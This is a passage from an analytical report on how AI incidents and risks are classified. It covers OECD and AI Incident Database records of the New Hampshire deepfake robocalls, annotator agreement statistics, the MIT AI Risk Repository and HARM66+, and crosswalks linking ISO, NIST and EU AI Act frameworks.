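- *AI-Generated Biden Deepfake Robocalls Used to Suppress Voter Turnout in New Hampshire* (2024), on the investigation, lists harm to the public interest, to rights and to reputation.
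- *AI-Generated Deepfake Robocall Targets New Hampshire Voters, Raising Election Security Fears* (2024) lists the public interest and rights.
- *AI-Generated Deepfakes Disrupt Elections and Spread Misinformation* (2024) merges the calls with manipulated media in India.
- *AI-Generated Biden Robocalls Lead to Voter Suppression Charges* (2024), on the indictment, lists the public interest and rights.
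- *Political Consultant Fined for AI-Generated Biden Robocalls* (2024) lists the public interest, rights and reputation.
- *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls impersonating Biden to suppress voters* (2025) lists only the public interest.

The calls themselves did not change between these records. The 2025 record describes them as "a violation of fundamental rights under applicable law" but does not list rights among its harm types. The monitor's software also grouped some unrelated articles with the calls. For example, one March 2024 record includes a Macedonian news report about the European Parliament's vote on the AI Act.

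AIAAIC reserves its data on impacts for premium members, so the public cannot see how it would label such a case. Abercrombie and colleagues mention the calls only as an example of deepfakes that disrupt elections. By their definitions, the calls fit at least four of the nine types: autonomy (impersonation), human rights (loss of the right to free elections), societal (degraded information) and political (damage to political institutions).

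Some of these differences are structural, because "malicious actors" is a cause and "public interest" is a consequence. Others look like omissions, such as the reputational harm that appears in only some of the OECD's records.

It is harder to say whether the calls harmed the election at all. New Hampshire's secretary of state told Reuters on the day of the primary that they were unlikely to affect the result. The AI Incident Database can include the calls without settling this, because it accepts alleged harms and near harms. Under AIAAIC's rules, an annotator could mark the impersonation as an actual harm and the loss of voting rights as a potential one. The OECD's monitor has to classify the calls as either an incident or a hazard, and its model had trouble doing so once the jury acquitted Kramer.

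Nine outlets ran a story on the acquittal under almost the same headline. The monitor's model labelled five of the articles as AI incidents and four as "complementary information", the category for updates and responses. The explanation it generated for the five was that the calls had done harm whatever the jury decided. For the other four, the explanation was that the acquittal meant nobody had legally established any harm. Of the 36 possible pairs of articles, 16 (44%) have matching labels.

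The monitor is probably more consistent overall than it was here, since this is one borderline story and some outlets may have edited it. It labelled dozens of articles about Kramer's indictment as incidents. But the model's reasoning about the acquittal is poor in the four cases. A jury decides whether prosecutors have proved a crime, and calls can mislead voters even if the person who ordered them is not guilty of one.

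### How often annotators agree

There is little published evidence on whether people would classify incidents more consistently. Abercrombie and colleagues ran the most systematic test, on AIAAIC's taxonomy. In nine rounds between February and April 2024, members of their working group made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. They compared the results, rewrote definitions that had caused disagreement, and annotated again.

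They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each mark ten harms as actual or potential, and they agree on eight, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. If ten of their 20 labels are "actual" and ten are "potential", two labels drawn at random will differ with a probability of 10/19, or about 0.53, so α = 1 − 0.2/0.53 ≈ 0.62. But if 18 of the 20 are "actual", two random labels will differ with a probability of only about 0.19, and α = 1 − 0.2/0.19 ≈ −0.05. The same 80% agreement can therefore be moderately good or slightly worse than chance.

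Abercrombie and colleagues do not report their alpha scores, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the working group had tested the taxonomy. Even a high score would be hard to interpret, because the annotators had helped write the definitions.

For language models, the main evidence on incidents comes from the MIT tracker. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how it works. A model first summarises the reports about an incident, identifies the harms and assigns the MIT categories. In a separate step, it rates the severity of each harm without the commentary in the original reports, which Mylius found contributed to errors.

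The severity scale's ten categories are based on CSET's framework and include physical harm, financial loss and harm to democratic norms. Mylius added the scale because the MIT taxonomy has no specific category for some harms that matter to policymakers, including deaths.

In spot checks, the severity ratings for about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points. Some differed by much more, which Mylius partly attributes to sparse or inconsistent reports. Disagreement was more common in qualitative categories than in quantitative ones.

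Mylius does not report how many incidents the spot checks covered, so the uncertainty in the error rate is unknown. If 4 out of 20 ratings were wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%. If 100 out of 500 were wrong, the range would be about 17% to 24%. Mylius calls the tool a proof of concept and advises readers to treat its trends as illustrative.

Other agreement figures measure slightly different things. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* reports 83% agreement between a language model and human coders, but that figure is for risks, not incidents, and is not corrected for chance. Allmendinger and colleagues found that two language models agreed closely on incidents, but two models can make the same mistake. The OECD's monitor displays its model's reasoning for each article, which makes errors easier to spot, but the records of the New Hampshire calls include no agreement scores.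 The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* also gives none for CSET, GMF or MIT.

### Why the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies

According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies because its developer, Sean McGregor, assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

This is a good reason to host taxonomies that cover different aspects of an incident. GMF, for example, covers the technology behind the New Hampshire calls, and CSET's framework covers the harm to voters. But hosting several taxonomies does less to accommodate people who disagree about the same aspect. If one annotator thinks the calls violated voting rights and another doesn't, adding a second taxonomy won't record their disagreement. The database would have to store both sets of labels under the same taxonomy.

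The policy also makes the database harder to search, because none of the hosted taxonomies covers every incident. Someone who searched by CSET's categories for harm to elections would miss the New Hampshire calls, one of the best-known cases. Language models could fill such gaps cheaply. By April 2025, Mylius's tool had processed the whole database for the tracker's own website.

### Whether a standard schema would help

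Avinash Agarwal and Manisha Nene, whose paper supplied the 2024 counts, propose that every database record incidents in the same 30 fields. Four of these would hold details about the person who submitted the report and be hidden from the public. In their comparison, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC had only five of the other 26 in common: an identifier, title, date, developer and deployer. Neither had fields for severity, cause, the version of the application, or harm to property, mental health or human rights.

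The comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out the taxonomies that the AI Incident Database hosts. The CSET taxonomy includes the sector where the system was used, and the GMF taxonomy includes the technology and the technical failure. Many incidents have no entries for these fields, however, so a standard set of fields would still be an improvement.

The schema would have helped with some of the problems in the New Hampshire case. It has fields for the date and place of the incident itself, whereas the OECD's records carry dates from February 2024 to June 2025. If all the records had included "21 January 2024, New Hampshire", software could easily have flagged them as possible duplicates. The schema also has a separate field for each of eight kinds of harm, so an annotator would be less likely to forget harm to reputation.

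A shared field can still hold a wrong or missing answer. Both databases already had fields for the developer and deployer, but the AI Incident Database lists the developer and deployer of these calls as unknown. The field for human rights harm has no option for "potential", so annotators who disagreed about whether the calls had stopped anyone from voting would still disagree. Agarwal and Nene also define legal and regulatory harm as any legal or regulatory consequence of an incident. Taken literally, this would make Kramer's $6 million fine a harm, although most people would consider it part of the remedy.

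Agarwal and Nene add to the schema a taxonomy for critical digital infrastructure, such as telecoms and power grids. Its incident types include network disruption, security breaches and failures to predict when equipment needs maintenance. The New Hampshire calls fit none of these well, because the telephone network worked as it should. This gap is reasonable in a specialised taxonomy, but a general database that adopted the schema would need different categories, and a second general database could easily choose different ones from the first. Agarwal and Nene do not test whether different people would fill in the fields the same way.

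The schema has no rule for deciding what belongs in a database. Agarwal and Nene object to several of AIAAIC's entries, including one about smog from gas turbines at a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI. They argue that no AI application caused the smog, so it was not an AI incident. The OECD's monitor is broader. In December 2026 it classed the loss of farmland and the water pollution caused by American data centres as an AI incident because the data centres support AI.

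Agarwal and Nene also doubt that a lawsuit over the use of copyrighted text to train OpenAI's models fits the OECD's definition. But that definition covers developing AI systems as well as using them, and it includes breaches of intellectual property law. The lawsuit could qualify if the court finds a breach. Before then, it could qualify only if an allegation is enough. The AI Incident Database accepts allegations, so the editors of two databases could fill in all 26 public fields identically and still disagree about whether to publish the record.

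## Attempts to list every AI risk

To prevent harms that no incident database has recorded yet, people need a list of what could go wrong. The largest collection of risks identified by researchers is the MIT AI Risk Repository. Its makers combined other people's lists and developed a taxonomy to classify the risks in them.

### How researchers built the MIT AI Risk Repository

In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched an index of academic papers and seven preprint servers for work on AI that mentioned a risk, harm or hazard and a framework, taxonomy or review. With papers from citations and experts' suggestions, they had 17,288 records, which they narrowed down in three steps:

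1. They screened the titles and abstracts of 7,945 records. Software predicted which records were most likely to be relevant and showed those first. Once relevant records stopped turning up, the team stopped too and left the other 9,343 unread.
2. They read 91 documents in full.
3. They included 43 of these: 21 from the database search, 13 from citations and 9 from experts.

The team knew of four important papers that the software should find, but the software ranked one of them several thousand places below the point where the team would otherwise have stopped reading. A different model put that paper among its first two suggestions. Other relevant documents could still be among the 9,343 that nobody read, although more than half of the 43 documents came from citations and experts rather than the search.

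People have since recommended another 122 documents. The team accepted 22 of the 44 that arrived by March 2025 and 9 of the 78 that arrived between then and December 2025, bringing the total to 74 documents. They copied the categories and subcategories of risk from each document, keeping the original wording where possible. The 2026 edition has 1,725 entries, some as broad as "privacy risks" and others much narrower.

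### Finding categories that fit

The team sorted the entries using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. Researchers choose the existing taxonomy that comes closest to what they need and try to place every entry in it. They then look for themes among the entries that don't fit, revise the categories, and try again until the categories work.

The team used this method twice, to build one taxonomy of causes and another of domains. Suppose one entry is the risk that developers train a hiring system on incomplete data and so make it unfair to women. This risk needs a label from each taxonomy: "human, unintentional and pre-deployment" for its cause, and "unfair discrimination" for its domain.

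The team started its classification of causes with Yampolskiy's pathways to dangerous AI. An appendix to the 2025 edition by Slattery and colleagues describes how the categories changed. Coders struggled with "cause" because it seemed to also include intent and timing, so they replaced it with "actor". This later became "entity", after an expert pointed out that a gun used to kill someone is not an actor. The option "other" covered cases ranging from vague descriptions to aliens, which one document mentioned.

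The team started its list of domains with Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy of language model risks, which has six areas and 20 kinds of risk. One researcher used it to classify 100 entries. The risks that most often did not fit were failures of the AI system itself, security flaws, and competition or poor governance among developers, so the team added a seventh domain and several subdomains. After another 100 entries, they reworded categories that applied only to language models. After the remaining 577, they separated AI that pursues its own goals from AI that has dangerous capabilities.

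This produced seven domains. The percentages below are from the 2025 edition:

| Domain | Subdomains | Example of a subdomain | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unequal performance across groups | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 12% | 68% |
| Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading information | 4% | 46% |
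| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 16% | 71% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance and unsafe use | 7% | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Competitive dynamics | 19% | 76% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Lack of transparency or interpretability | 26% | 75% |

The first six domains still closely follow Weidinger's six areas. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting taxonomy acts as a "lens" on everything after it. If they had started with the overview of catastrophic risks by Hendrycks and colleagues, which has an AI race as one of its four categories, competition between developers would probably have become a whole domain instead of one of the repository's 24 subdomains.

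### What individual taxonomies leave out

None of the 74 documents covers all 24 subdomains. In the 2026 edition, documents cover 8 subdomains on average, with a range of 1 to 20. In the 2025 edition, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* covered the most, with 19 (79%).

Slattery and colleagues conclude that existing taxonomies could leave significant gaps in how organisations assess and manage risk. This is a fair warning to anyone who relies on a single taxonomy for everything, but many of the documents were never meant to be complete. One deals only with risks that arise when many AI agents interact, so it covers a single subdomain. The team also built the subdomains by pooling all the documents, so a typical document was almost bound to cover only some of them.

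The subdomains are still useful as a checklist. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares them with the risks that OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities prioritises for evaluation. A subdomain missing from such a policy is worth asking about, but its absence does not prove neglect, because a company might deal with a risk such as discrimination in a different policy.

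### Weaknesses of the repository

The repository includes only documents in English. In the 2025 edition, 29 of the 65 documents had a corresponding author in the United States or the United Kingdom, compared with nine in China. The team also excluded taxonomies that cover a single region, economic sector or category of risk. These rules kept the project manageable, but they favour risks that people discuss in general terms. For example, a medical taxonomy could have a category for AI systems that start to misread scans after a hospital buys a new scanner, but in the repository this risk would fall under the broader category "lack of capability or robustness". Slattery and colleagues recommend specialised taxonomies for narrow fields such as medical diagnosis.

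One person extracted each risk and another classified it. The team discussed difficult cases but has not tested whether outsiders would classify new risks the same way. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* compares human classifications with a language model's, which gives some idea of where people might disagree. One entry describes an ideal system that someone uses for a purpose its creators did not intend. The human coders classified it under AI system safety and the model classified it under malicious actors, and either seems reasonable.

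Such overlaps are common, and coders handle them differently in the two taxonomies. If a risk fits two domains, they choose the more relevant one. If it fits two answers to a question about cause, such as both before and after deployment, they choose "other", which they also use when the source doesn't give an answer. A reader who sees "other" therefore can't tell whether the source gave two answers or none.

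The team also classified risks as the original authors phrased them. If a document warned that "the model generates" insults, the team would list AI as the cause, even if the author blamed the people who trained the model. In the 2026 edition, AI is the listed cause of 42% of risks and humans are the listed cause of 38%. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the first group with technical standards and the second with training requirements. This seems unwise, because the split partly reflects authors' wording, and better training for developers could prevent many of the insults.

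A similar mistake is to treat the most common risks in the database as the most important. Toxic content makes up 8% of the risks in the 2025 edition, while cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up 5%. But 33% of the documents mention toxic content, while 57% mention cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The ranking depends on whether one counts risks or documents, because an author who divides a topic finely adds more risks. AIR 2024, for example, has 72 categories just for combinations of privacy violations and types of data.

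Neither count measures how dangerous the risks are. Competitive dynamics accounts for about 1% of the risks in the 2025 edition, yet it tied for the highest average severity in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository does not record how likely or severe risks are, or how they interact.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues make the more practical criticism that the repository does not show how to measure any of its risks. They call it "a map of the territory, not a tool for traversing it". An auditor who reads that a bank's chatbot might leak private data still has to decide what to type into it, how many times to try, and how many leaks are too many. This is a reason to add a more detailed taxonomy for auditors, but it does not make the repository wrong.

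### Whether a list can be exhaustive

The repository has more than doubled in size since its first edition, but its taxonomy has hardly changed:

| Edition | Documents | Risks | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 43 | 777 | 23 |
| 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| 2026 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

The number of risks grew by 122%, but the number of subdomains grew by only one, so most of the new entries are probably new descriptions of familiar risks. For example, if one document describes cloned voices in phone scams and another describes fake investment advisers, they add two entries, but both belong under fraud.

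The one new subdomain is multi-agent risks. As an example, Slattery and colleagues cite an experiment with driving models that had learned either American or Indian conventions for making way for emergency vehicles. The models blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, even though they all had the goal of clearing a path. Testing each model alone might have revealed no problem, so a list without this category could lead a company to skip testing them together.

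The stable number of subdomains is weaker evidence of completeness than it looks. Broad categories can absorb almost any new risk. For example, "lack of capability or robustness" would cover most failures of technologies not yet invented. The team's rules for including documents may also have kept out new kinds of risk. Multi-agent risks entered the repository largely through a document solely about them, which the team might have excluded if it had applied its rule against single-category documents more strictly.

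A taxonomy can easily cover every risk if its categories are very broad. "Harm to people" and "harm to anything else" cover every possible harm, but they don't help anyone decide what to test. More specific categories are more useful but also more likely to leave something out. The repository's 24 subdomains are a reasonable compromise, but the team still could not assign 219 of the 1,725 entries (13%) to a domain, because the descriptions lacked detail or did not fit the team's definition of risk.

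A review of published lists also can't include a risk that nobody has written about, so at best it is complete for the literature up to a certain date. Slattery and colleagues try to keep theirs current by reviewing new documents twice a year, and they promise to say on the website if the updates stop.

Updates can make a taxonomy's numbering inconsistent. In the journal article, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, on the project's website, reverses the two numbers. If two organisations used different versions and exchanged data using only the numbers, one could record the other's romance scam case under cyberattacks and weapons.

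In the 2025 edition, Slattery and colleagues write that they do not expect everyone to accept the repository or find it suitable for every purpose. They hope it will reduce "illusory disagreements" and make the real ones easier to manage.

### What developers write about their own models

Comparing a list with material its makers did not use is a better test than counting its entries. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* did this with model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. In July 2024, it collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models.

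Only 64,116 of the cards (14%) had a section on risks. In 52,983 of these, developers had left the website's template unchanged, and in many others they had copied the text from another card. After removing duplicate sections, the researchers had 2,672 cards. They used a language model to extract the risks and sort them into categories, then removed similar ones by hand, which left 2,863 distinct risks.

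They compared these with 967 risks from the MIT repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Developers mostly wrote about technical problems, such as bias, safety and the limitations of their models. These problems account for over half of the harms in the incident database. Researchers wrote more about governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which account for fewer than 15% of incidents. Both groups paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, perhaps because these depend on how other people use a model.

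The study is good evidence that developers and researchers worry about different things, but it could not have found a gap in the MIT taxonomy. The language model had to put every risk in the most suitable existing category, even if the risk was of an entirely new kind. The cards also predate the widespread use of AI agents, and people who share models on Hugging Face may have different concerns from the companies that build the most powerful models.

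### Risks that develop slowly

Incident databases and reviews of the literature are both likely to miss harms that build up gradually. Suppose a nurse uses an AI agent for two years to spot patients who are about to deteriorate, and slowly loses the ability to do it without help. Nothing happens on any one day that a journalist could report. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) tries to find such risks by starting from people's jobs.

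They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, covering 209 jobs in 20 industries. For each task, they asked a language model to describe up to five ways using an AI agent could go wrong. This produced 8,356 scenarios. They added 233 real cases, then extended an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks whenever a scenario did not fit it. The extended taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

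The largest category was erroneous actions by agents (30.6% of scenarios), followed by capability erosion (21.3%), in which workers lose skills or the ability to oversee the agent. Both occurred mostly when agents helped workers rather than replacing them, which suggests that keeping a person involved does not by itself make a system safe.

The percentages do not show how common these risks are in real workplaces. The researchers' prompt told the model to consider how people interact with agents, so many scenarios about that were to be expected. Forty-five workers rated 450 scenarios from their own jobs and gave them an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility, though a plausible scenario can still be very unlikely. A second language model rated all the scenarios and gave them 4.81, which suggests that models slightly overrate the plausibility of each other's scenarios.

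The MIT taxonomy partly covers capability erosion. Its subdomain on loss of human agency mentions people becoming "cognitively enfeebled", and another subdomain covers overreliance. But the human-computer interaction domain makes up only 7% of the risks in the 2025 edition of the repository. The workplace study therefore mainly adds detail and emphasis. The detail seems to help. When 26 workers classified risks with different taxonomies, they preferred the study's taxonomy to a recent one for generative AI in 64% of comparisons, excluding ties.

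### What people complain about online

Rowe and colleagues started with 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model selected the 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI, and the researchers built their taxonomy from these. It covered the main risks on experts' lists but divided some more finely, especially privacy violations. It also showed changes over time, such as growing concern about AI agents that expose private data and about employers who adopt AI too early.

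The taxonomy's coverage depended on the filter. To test it, two researchers checked 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. The published scores imply that 35 of the accepted posts and one of the rejected posts were about AI harm. If the same proportions hold for the full dataset, about 170,000 of its 575,000 posts are not about AI harm.

In the test, the filter found 35 of the 36 relevant posts, a recall of 97%. But the test used equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts, while in the full dataset the filter rejected about nine times as many as it accepted. If one in 50 of the 5.1 million rejected posts was relevant, the filter missed about 100,000 relevant posts and found about 400,000, a recall of roughly 80%. This estimate is based on a single error, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Missing a fifth of the relevant posts could hide rare complaints,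 though it would matter little for common ones.

The definition of harm also shaped the results. Rowe and colleagues counted fear of AI as a harm if the author expressed real anxiety or dread, but most other taxonomies do not count fear. They also excluded posts that did not explicitly mention AI. Someone who loses a welfare payment because of an algorithm may never learn that an algorithm was involved, so this method would miss that harm even if they posted about it.

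This study and the one on workplaces mostly found finer divisions within areas the MIT taxonomy already covers, and different proportions. Neither found a large area of risk that the taxonomy lacks. This suggests that broad categories may be fairly complete for the AI systems people use now, while detailed ones will need regular revision.

### Deriving harms from ethical theory

HARM66+, a taxonomy by Khan and Prithula, separates harms to people as individuals from harms to everything else, such as infrastructure, institutions and nature. Below these two divisions are 11 categories and more than 66 types of harm. Khan and Prithula drew on existing lists too, but they also checked the categories against 11 ethical theories, including utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on well-being, and rights-based ethics. They wanted a list that people could accept even if they disagreed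 about ethics.

For each category, Khan and Prithula rated whether each theory treats the harm as directly wrong, indirectly wrong, or wrong only under certain conditions. The published averages imply that these ratings scored 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Physical or medical harm received ten 3s and one 2, averaging about 2.91. Digital and technological harm had the lowest average, 1.64. Khan and Prithula report at least moderate consensus on all 11 categories, with statistically significant results.

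The significance tests add little because they check whether an average differs from zero, and no theory received a zero for any category, so significant results were almost guaranteed. The broad categories also make the consensus easier to reach. A utilitarian and a defender of rights can both oppose "political, legal or expressional harm" and still disagree about whether a government causes such harm by banning chatbots from discussing elections.

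Khan and Prithula designed the taxonomy to be complete and its categories to be mutually exclusive. They tested each category by asking whether some important harms would lose part of their moral meaning without it, and all 11 passed. But this test only shows that each category is needed, not that the categories cover every harm or avoid overlap. For example, if one category covered lost wages and identity theft, and another covered identity theft and defamation, both would pass, because removing the first would leave out lost wages and removing the second would leave out defamation. The two categories would still overlap on identity theft and omit physical injuries such as a crushed hand.

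HARM66+ seems to contain overlaps. If a company replaces 50 clerks with AI, the result could be classed as "workforce and employment harm", in the economic and corporate category, or as "job loss and economic insecurity", in the financial and occupational category. These could be two separate harms, one to the economy and one to the clerks. But the same case also fits a third type, "AI and automation harm", which describes a cause.

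The evidence for completeness is somewhat better. Khan and Prithula report that the taxonomy covers all the harms in more than 1,500 incidents from AIAAIC's collection. They also tried it on harms from 16 works of science fiction, which extends the test from reported harms to ones that have not happened, although novelists tend to choose dramatic disasters over gradual harms such as loss of skill.

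Compiling lists, as the MIT team did, gives every entry a source that readers can check, but it leaves out any risk the sources missed. Starting from ethical theory can bring in victims whom few people write about. HARM66+ has a type for harm to animals, and its list of possible victims includes the dead, whose digital identity someone could misuse. The MIT taxonomy has no subdomain for either. But a theory can justify a category only to people who accept it, and someone who believes that nothing can harm the dead will see that entry as a mistake.

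## Translating one taxonomy into another

Few organisations will abandon a taxonomy they have used for years, because their old records depend on it. A crosswalk lets them keep it and still use other people's data. For example, a hospital that files its AI failures under IBM's categories could look up the matching NIST categories when an American agency asks for them.

### How to make a crosswalk

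People making a crosswalk first choose which version of each taxonomy to compare. They then take each category in the first taxonomy, read its definition, and look for categories in the second that cover some of the same cases. For each pair, they ask whether everything in the first category (A) fits the second (B), and whether everything in B fits A. The answers determine which relation they record. The usual names for these relations come from SKOS, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for vocabularies.

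Galdon Clavell and colleagues used them to link the Eticas taxonomy to 18 other frameworks. The first four examples below are theirs, and the last is invented:

| Relation | Does all of A fit B? | Does all of B fit A? | Example (A → B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | Yes | Leakage of personal data → IBM's "revealing personal information in output" |
| Broader | Yes | No | Worse outcomes for protected groups → NIST's "harmful bias and homogenisation" |
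| Narrower | No | Yes | Leakage of personal data → attacks on confidentiality, in the EU's AI Act |
| Close | Mostly | Mostly | Leakage of personal data → "unauthorised data disclosure", in a W3C vocabulary |
| Related | No, but the two are connected | No | Unrepresentative training data → unfair discrimination |

Eticas's auditors made these judgements by hand and call them tentative. At least one looks wrong. They record leakage of personal data as an exact match for the MIT repository's privacy subdomain, but that subdomain is broader, because it also covers AI systems correctly inferring private facts without any leak.

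Definitions also change between versions. In version 3.0.0 of its taxonomy, Eticas widened the leakage category to include confidential business information. IBM's category covers only personal information, so a match that was exact for the previous version probably no longer is. Readers couldn't tell this from a crosswalk that doesn't list version numbers.

### Why chains of close matches drift

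Linking each of 18 frameworks directly to every other would take 153 crosswalks (18 × 17 ÷ 2), whereas linking each one to Eticas's taxonomy takes only 18. The disadvantage is that translating one framework into another through Eticas's taxonomy relies on two matches instead of one.

Suppose category A covers incidents 1 to 10, B covers 3 to 12, and C covers 5 to 14. A and B share eight incidents, as do B and C, so both pairs are close matches. But A and C share only six. If the pattern continues, the sixth category covers incidents 11 to 20 and shares no incidents with the first. For this reason, SKOS lets software chain exact matches but not close ones.

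A chain of matches can go wrong in fewer steps if it connects different kinds of things. Eticas's category for worse outcomes among protected groups has ten matches in eight frameworks, of which nine are close and one is broader. One close match is "discrimination" in the W3C vocabulary. Another is a control for assessing the effects of AI systems in ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Someone who chained these two matches would wrongly conclude that discrimination and assessing a system's effects are close in meaning.

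Galdon Clavell and colleagues avoided exact matches here because a harm and an activity are different kinds of thing. "Related" would have been a safer label than "close", which suggests that one can stand in for the other.

### What totals leave out

Even an error-free crosswalk cannot recover information that nobody published. Suppose two agencies classify the same 100 incidents. The first reports that 60 were deliberate, and the second reports that 50 caused financial loss. A minister who wants to know how many deliberate incidents caused financial loss cannot work it out from these totals.

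The answer is at most 50, because only 50 incidents caused financial loss. It is at least 10, because 40 incidents were not deliberate, and even if all 40 caused financial loss, the other 10 losses must have been deliberate. In general, if *a* of *n* incidents fall in one category and *b* in the other:

max(0, *a* + *b* − *n*) ≤ number in both ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

The minister's staff could multiply 60% by 50% and estimate 30%. But this assumes that deliberate incidents are no more likely than accidents to cost money, which is doubtful when many deliberate incidents are scams.

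Some crosswalks would narrow the range. If everything in B also belonged in A, exactly 50 incidents would be in both. An exact match would be inconsistent with the totals, because at least 10 incidents are in A but not B. A "close" or "related" match would not determine how many incidents are in both.

Ideally, both agencies would publish their labels for each incident under a shared incident number. If that would reveal confidential details, they need to publish only one more total, the number of incidents that fit both categories. Suppose the first agency reports that 40 of its 60 deliberate incidents caused financial loss. Then 20 were deliberate but caused no financial loss, 10 caused financial loss by accident, and 30 were not deliberate and caused no financial loss.

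Translating between larger taxonomies requires more figures. If every incident belongs to exactly one of *m* categories in one taxonomy and one of *n* in the other, someone who knows the total for each category still needs up to (*m* − 1) × (*n* − 1) more numbers to work out how many incidents each pair of categories shares. For the seven MIT domains and NIST's 12 risks of generative AI, that is at most 6 × 11 = 66.

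Reclassifying only a random sample takes less work. If the first agency checks 20 of its 60 deliberate incidents and finds that 14 caused financial loss, the best estimate for all 60 is 42, with a plausible range of roughly 30 to 50. That may be precise enough for the minister, but not for someone checking whether the number has risen by three since last year.

### Crosswalks that software can read

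IBM's taxonomy comes with free software for translating one taxonomy into another. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes this software, Risk Atlas Nexus, which links IBM's taxonomy to AIR 2024 and to taxonomies from NIST, MIT and OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The software is meant partly for organisations that have already sorted their records by one taxonomy and want to adopt another.

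Nexus stores its matches in the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM), a table format with one match per row. Each row identifies the two categories, the relation between them, and how the match was made, such as by human judgement or by automatic comparison of labels. It can also give the match's author and a confidence level. A cautious user could therefore ignore every match that software proposed and nobody checked.

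The atlas's page on hallucination, for example, lists NIST's "confabulation" and OWASP's "overreliance" as its two "related risks". Confabulation is nearly a synonym for hallucination, but overreliance is a different problem. If a chatbot invents a court case and a lawyer cites it without checking, the model has hallucinated and the lawyer has relied on it too much. If the lawyer checks and deletes the case, the model has still hallucinated, but the lawyer has not relied on it too much.

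The difference matters because Nexus also links risks to safeguards. Software that compares answers with their sources may reduce hallucination, while overreliance may call for better staff training. The paper's main text reports no test of how accurate the matches are.

Golpayegani and colleagues provide common terms for describing each case instead of matching categories directly. Their AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) defines 56 kinds of thing, such as purposes, risk sources and consequences, and the relations between them. Their Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 more specific terms, including 118 purposes and 44 risk sources.

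Golpayegani and colleagues give the example of Uber's identity check, which used facial recognition to confirm that the person driving was the registered driver. If the system failed to recognise a driver twice in a row, the driver lost the contract with Uber and could lose a licence. It failed more often for some ethnic minorities. AIRO records the system's capability (facial recognition), the people subject to it (drivers), the source of the risk and the harm separately, so people can find the same record by searching for either the capability or the harm. The researchers also link the case to the AI Act's high-risk category for decisions about working relationships.

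AIRO also connects ISO's definition of risk, which concerns an organisation's objectives, with the AI Act's, which concerns harm. In AIRO, a "consequence" is the direct effect on objectives, and an "impact" is the resulting effect on people, society or the environment. A company can record both, so it does not have to choose between the definitions.

By October 2026, AIRO and VAIR had also become part of the Data Privacy Vocabulary. A W3C community group has developed this vocabulary since 2019, originally for data protection law. Members had to agree on the terms before adding them. A company can now use one vocabulary for its records under both data protection law and the AI Act.

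Golpayegani and colleagues used software to check AIRO and VAIR for logical contradictions and common design mistakes, and to score how easy they are to find and reuse. The results were good, and the team explains most of the warnings as deliberate choices. But these tests cannot show whether two people would describe the Uber case the same way, and the paper models only three cases, one of them invented.

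A common vocabulary is also useful only if others adopt it. Golpayegani and colleagues analysed 121 studies that cite their work, though ten are duplicates, leaving 111. They found that 22 studies reused AIRO and eight reused VAIR, but only two used AIRO through the Data Privacy Vocabulary.

### Three frameworks, eight domains and three verdicts

Companies often want a crosswalk so that they can do the same paperwork once instead of three times. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, from August 2026, maps ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's risk management framework and the EU's AI Act onto eight domains:

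1. accountability and organisational governance
2. risk and impact assessment
3. data governance and quality
4. transparency, documentation and records
5. human oversight
6. robustness, accuracy and security
7. monitoring after release
8. suppliers, other third parties and general-purpose models

Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which scans a radiologist should examine first. Under the fifth domain, the hospital could write one document explaining how the radiologist can overrule the system. That document would help it meet the AI Act's article on human oversight, ISO's controls on the same subject, and NIST's guidance on how people and AI work together.

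The paper warns that such a mapping sometimes "silently fails". This happens when two requirements cover the same subject but differ in legal force, in what they apply to, or in what they mean by risk. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation's procedures, while much of the AI Act applies to individual systems. A bank with excellent, ISO-certified procedures for checking data could still train its credit-scoring system on data that breaches the Act. A mapping that only matched ISO's data controls to the Act's article on data would show no gap.

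EU law is supposed to provide a partial link between standards and legal requirements. Once the EU adopts harmonised standards for the Act, a company that follows them will be legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Until then, the paper argues, a company that mistakes a voluntary certificate for proof of legal compliance could be liable.

Differences in what "risk" means are the reason the paper keeps three separate verdicts on each system:

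- The AI Act's verdict depends mainly on whether the system's intended purpose is on a list.
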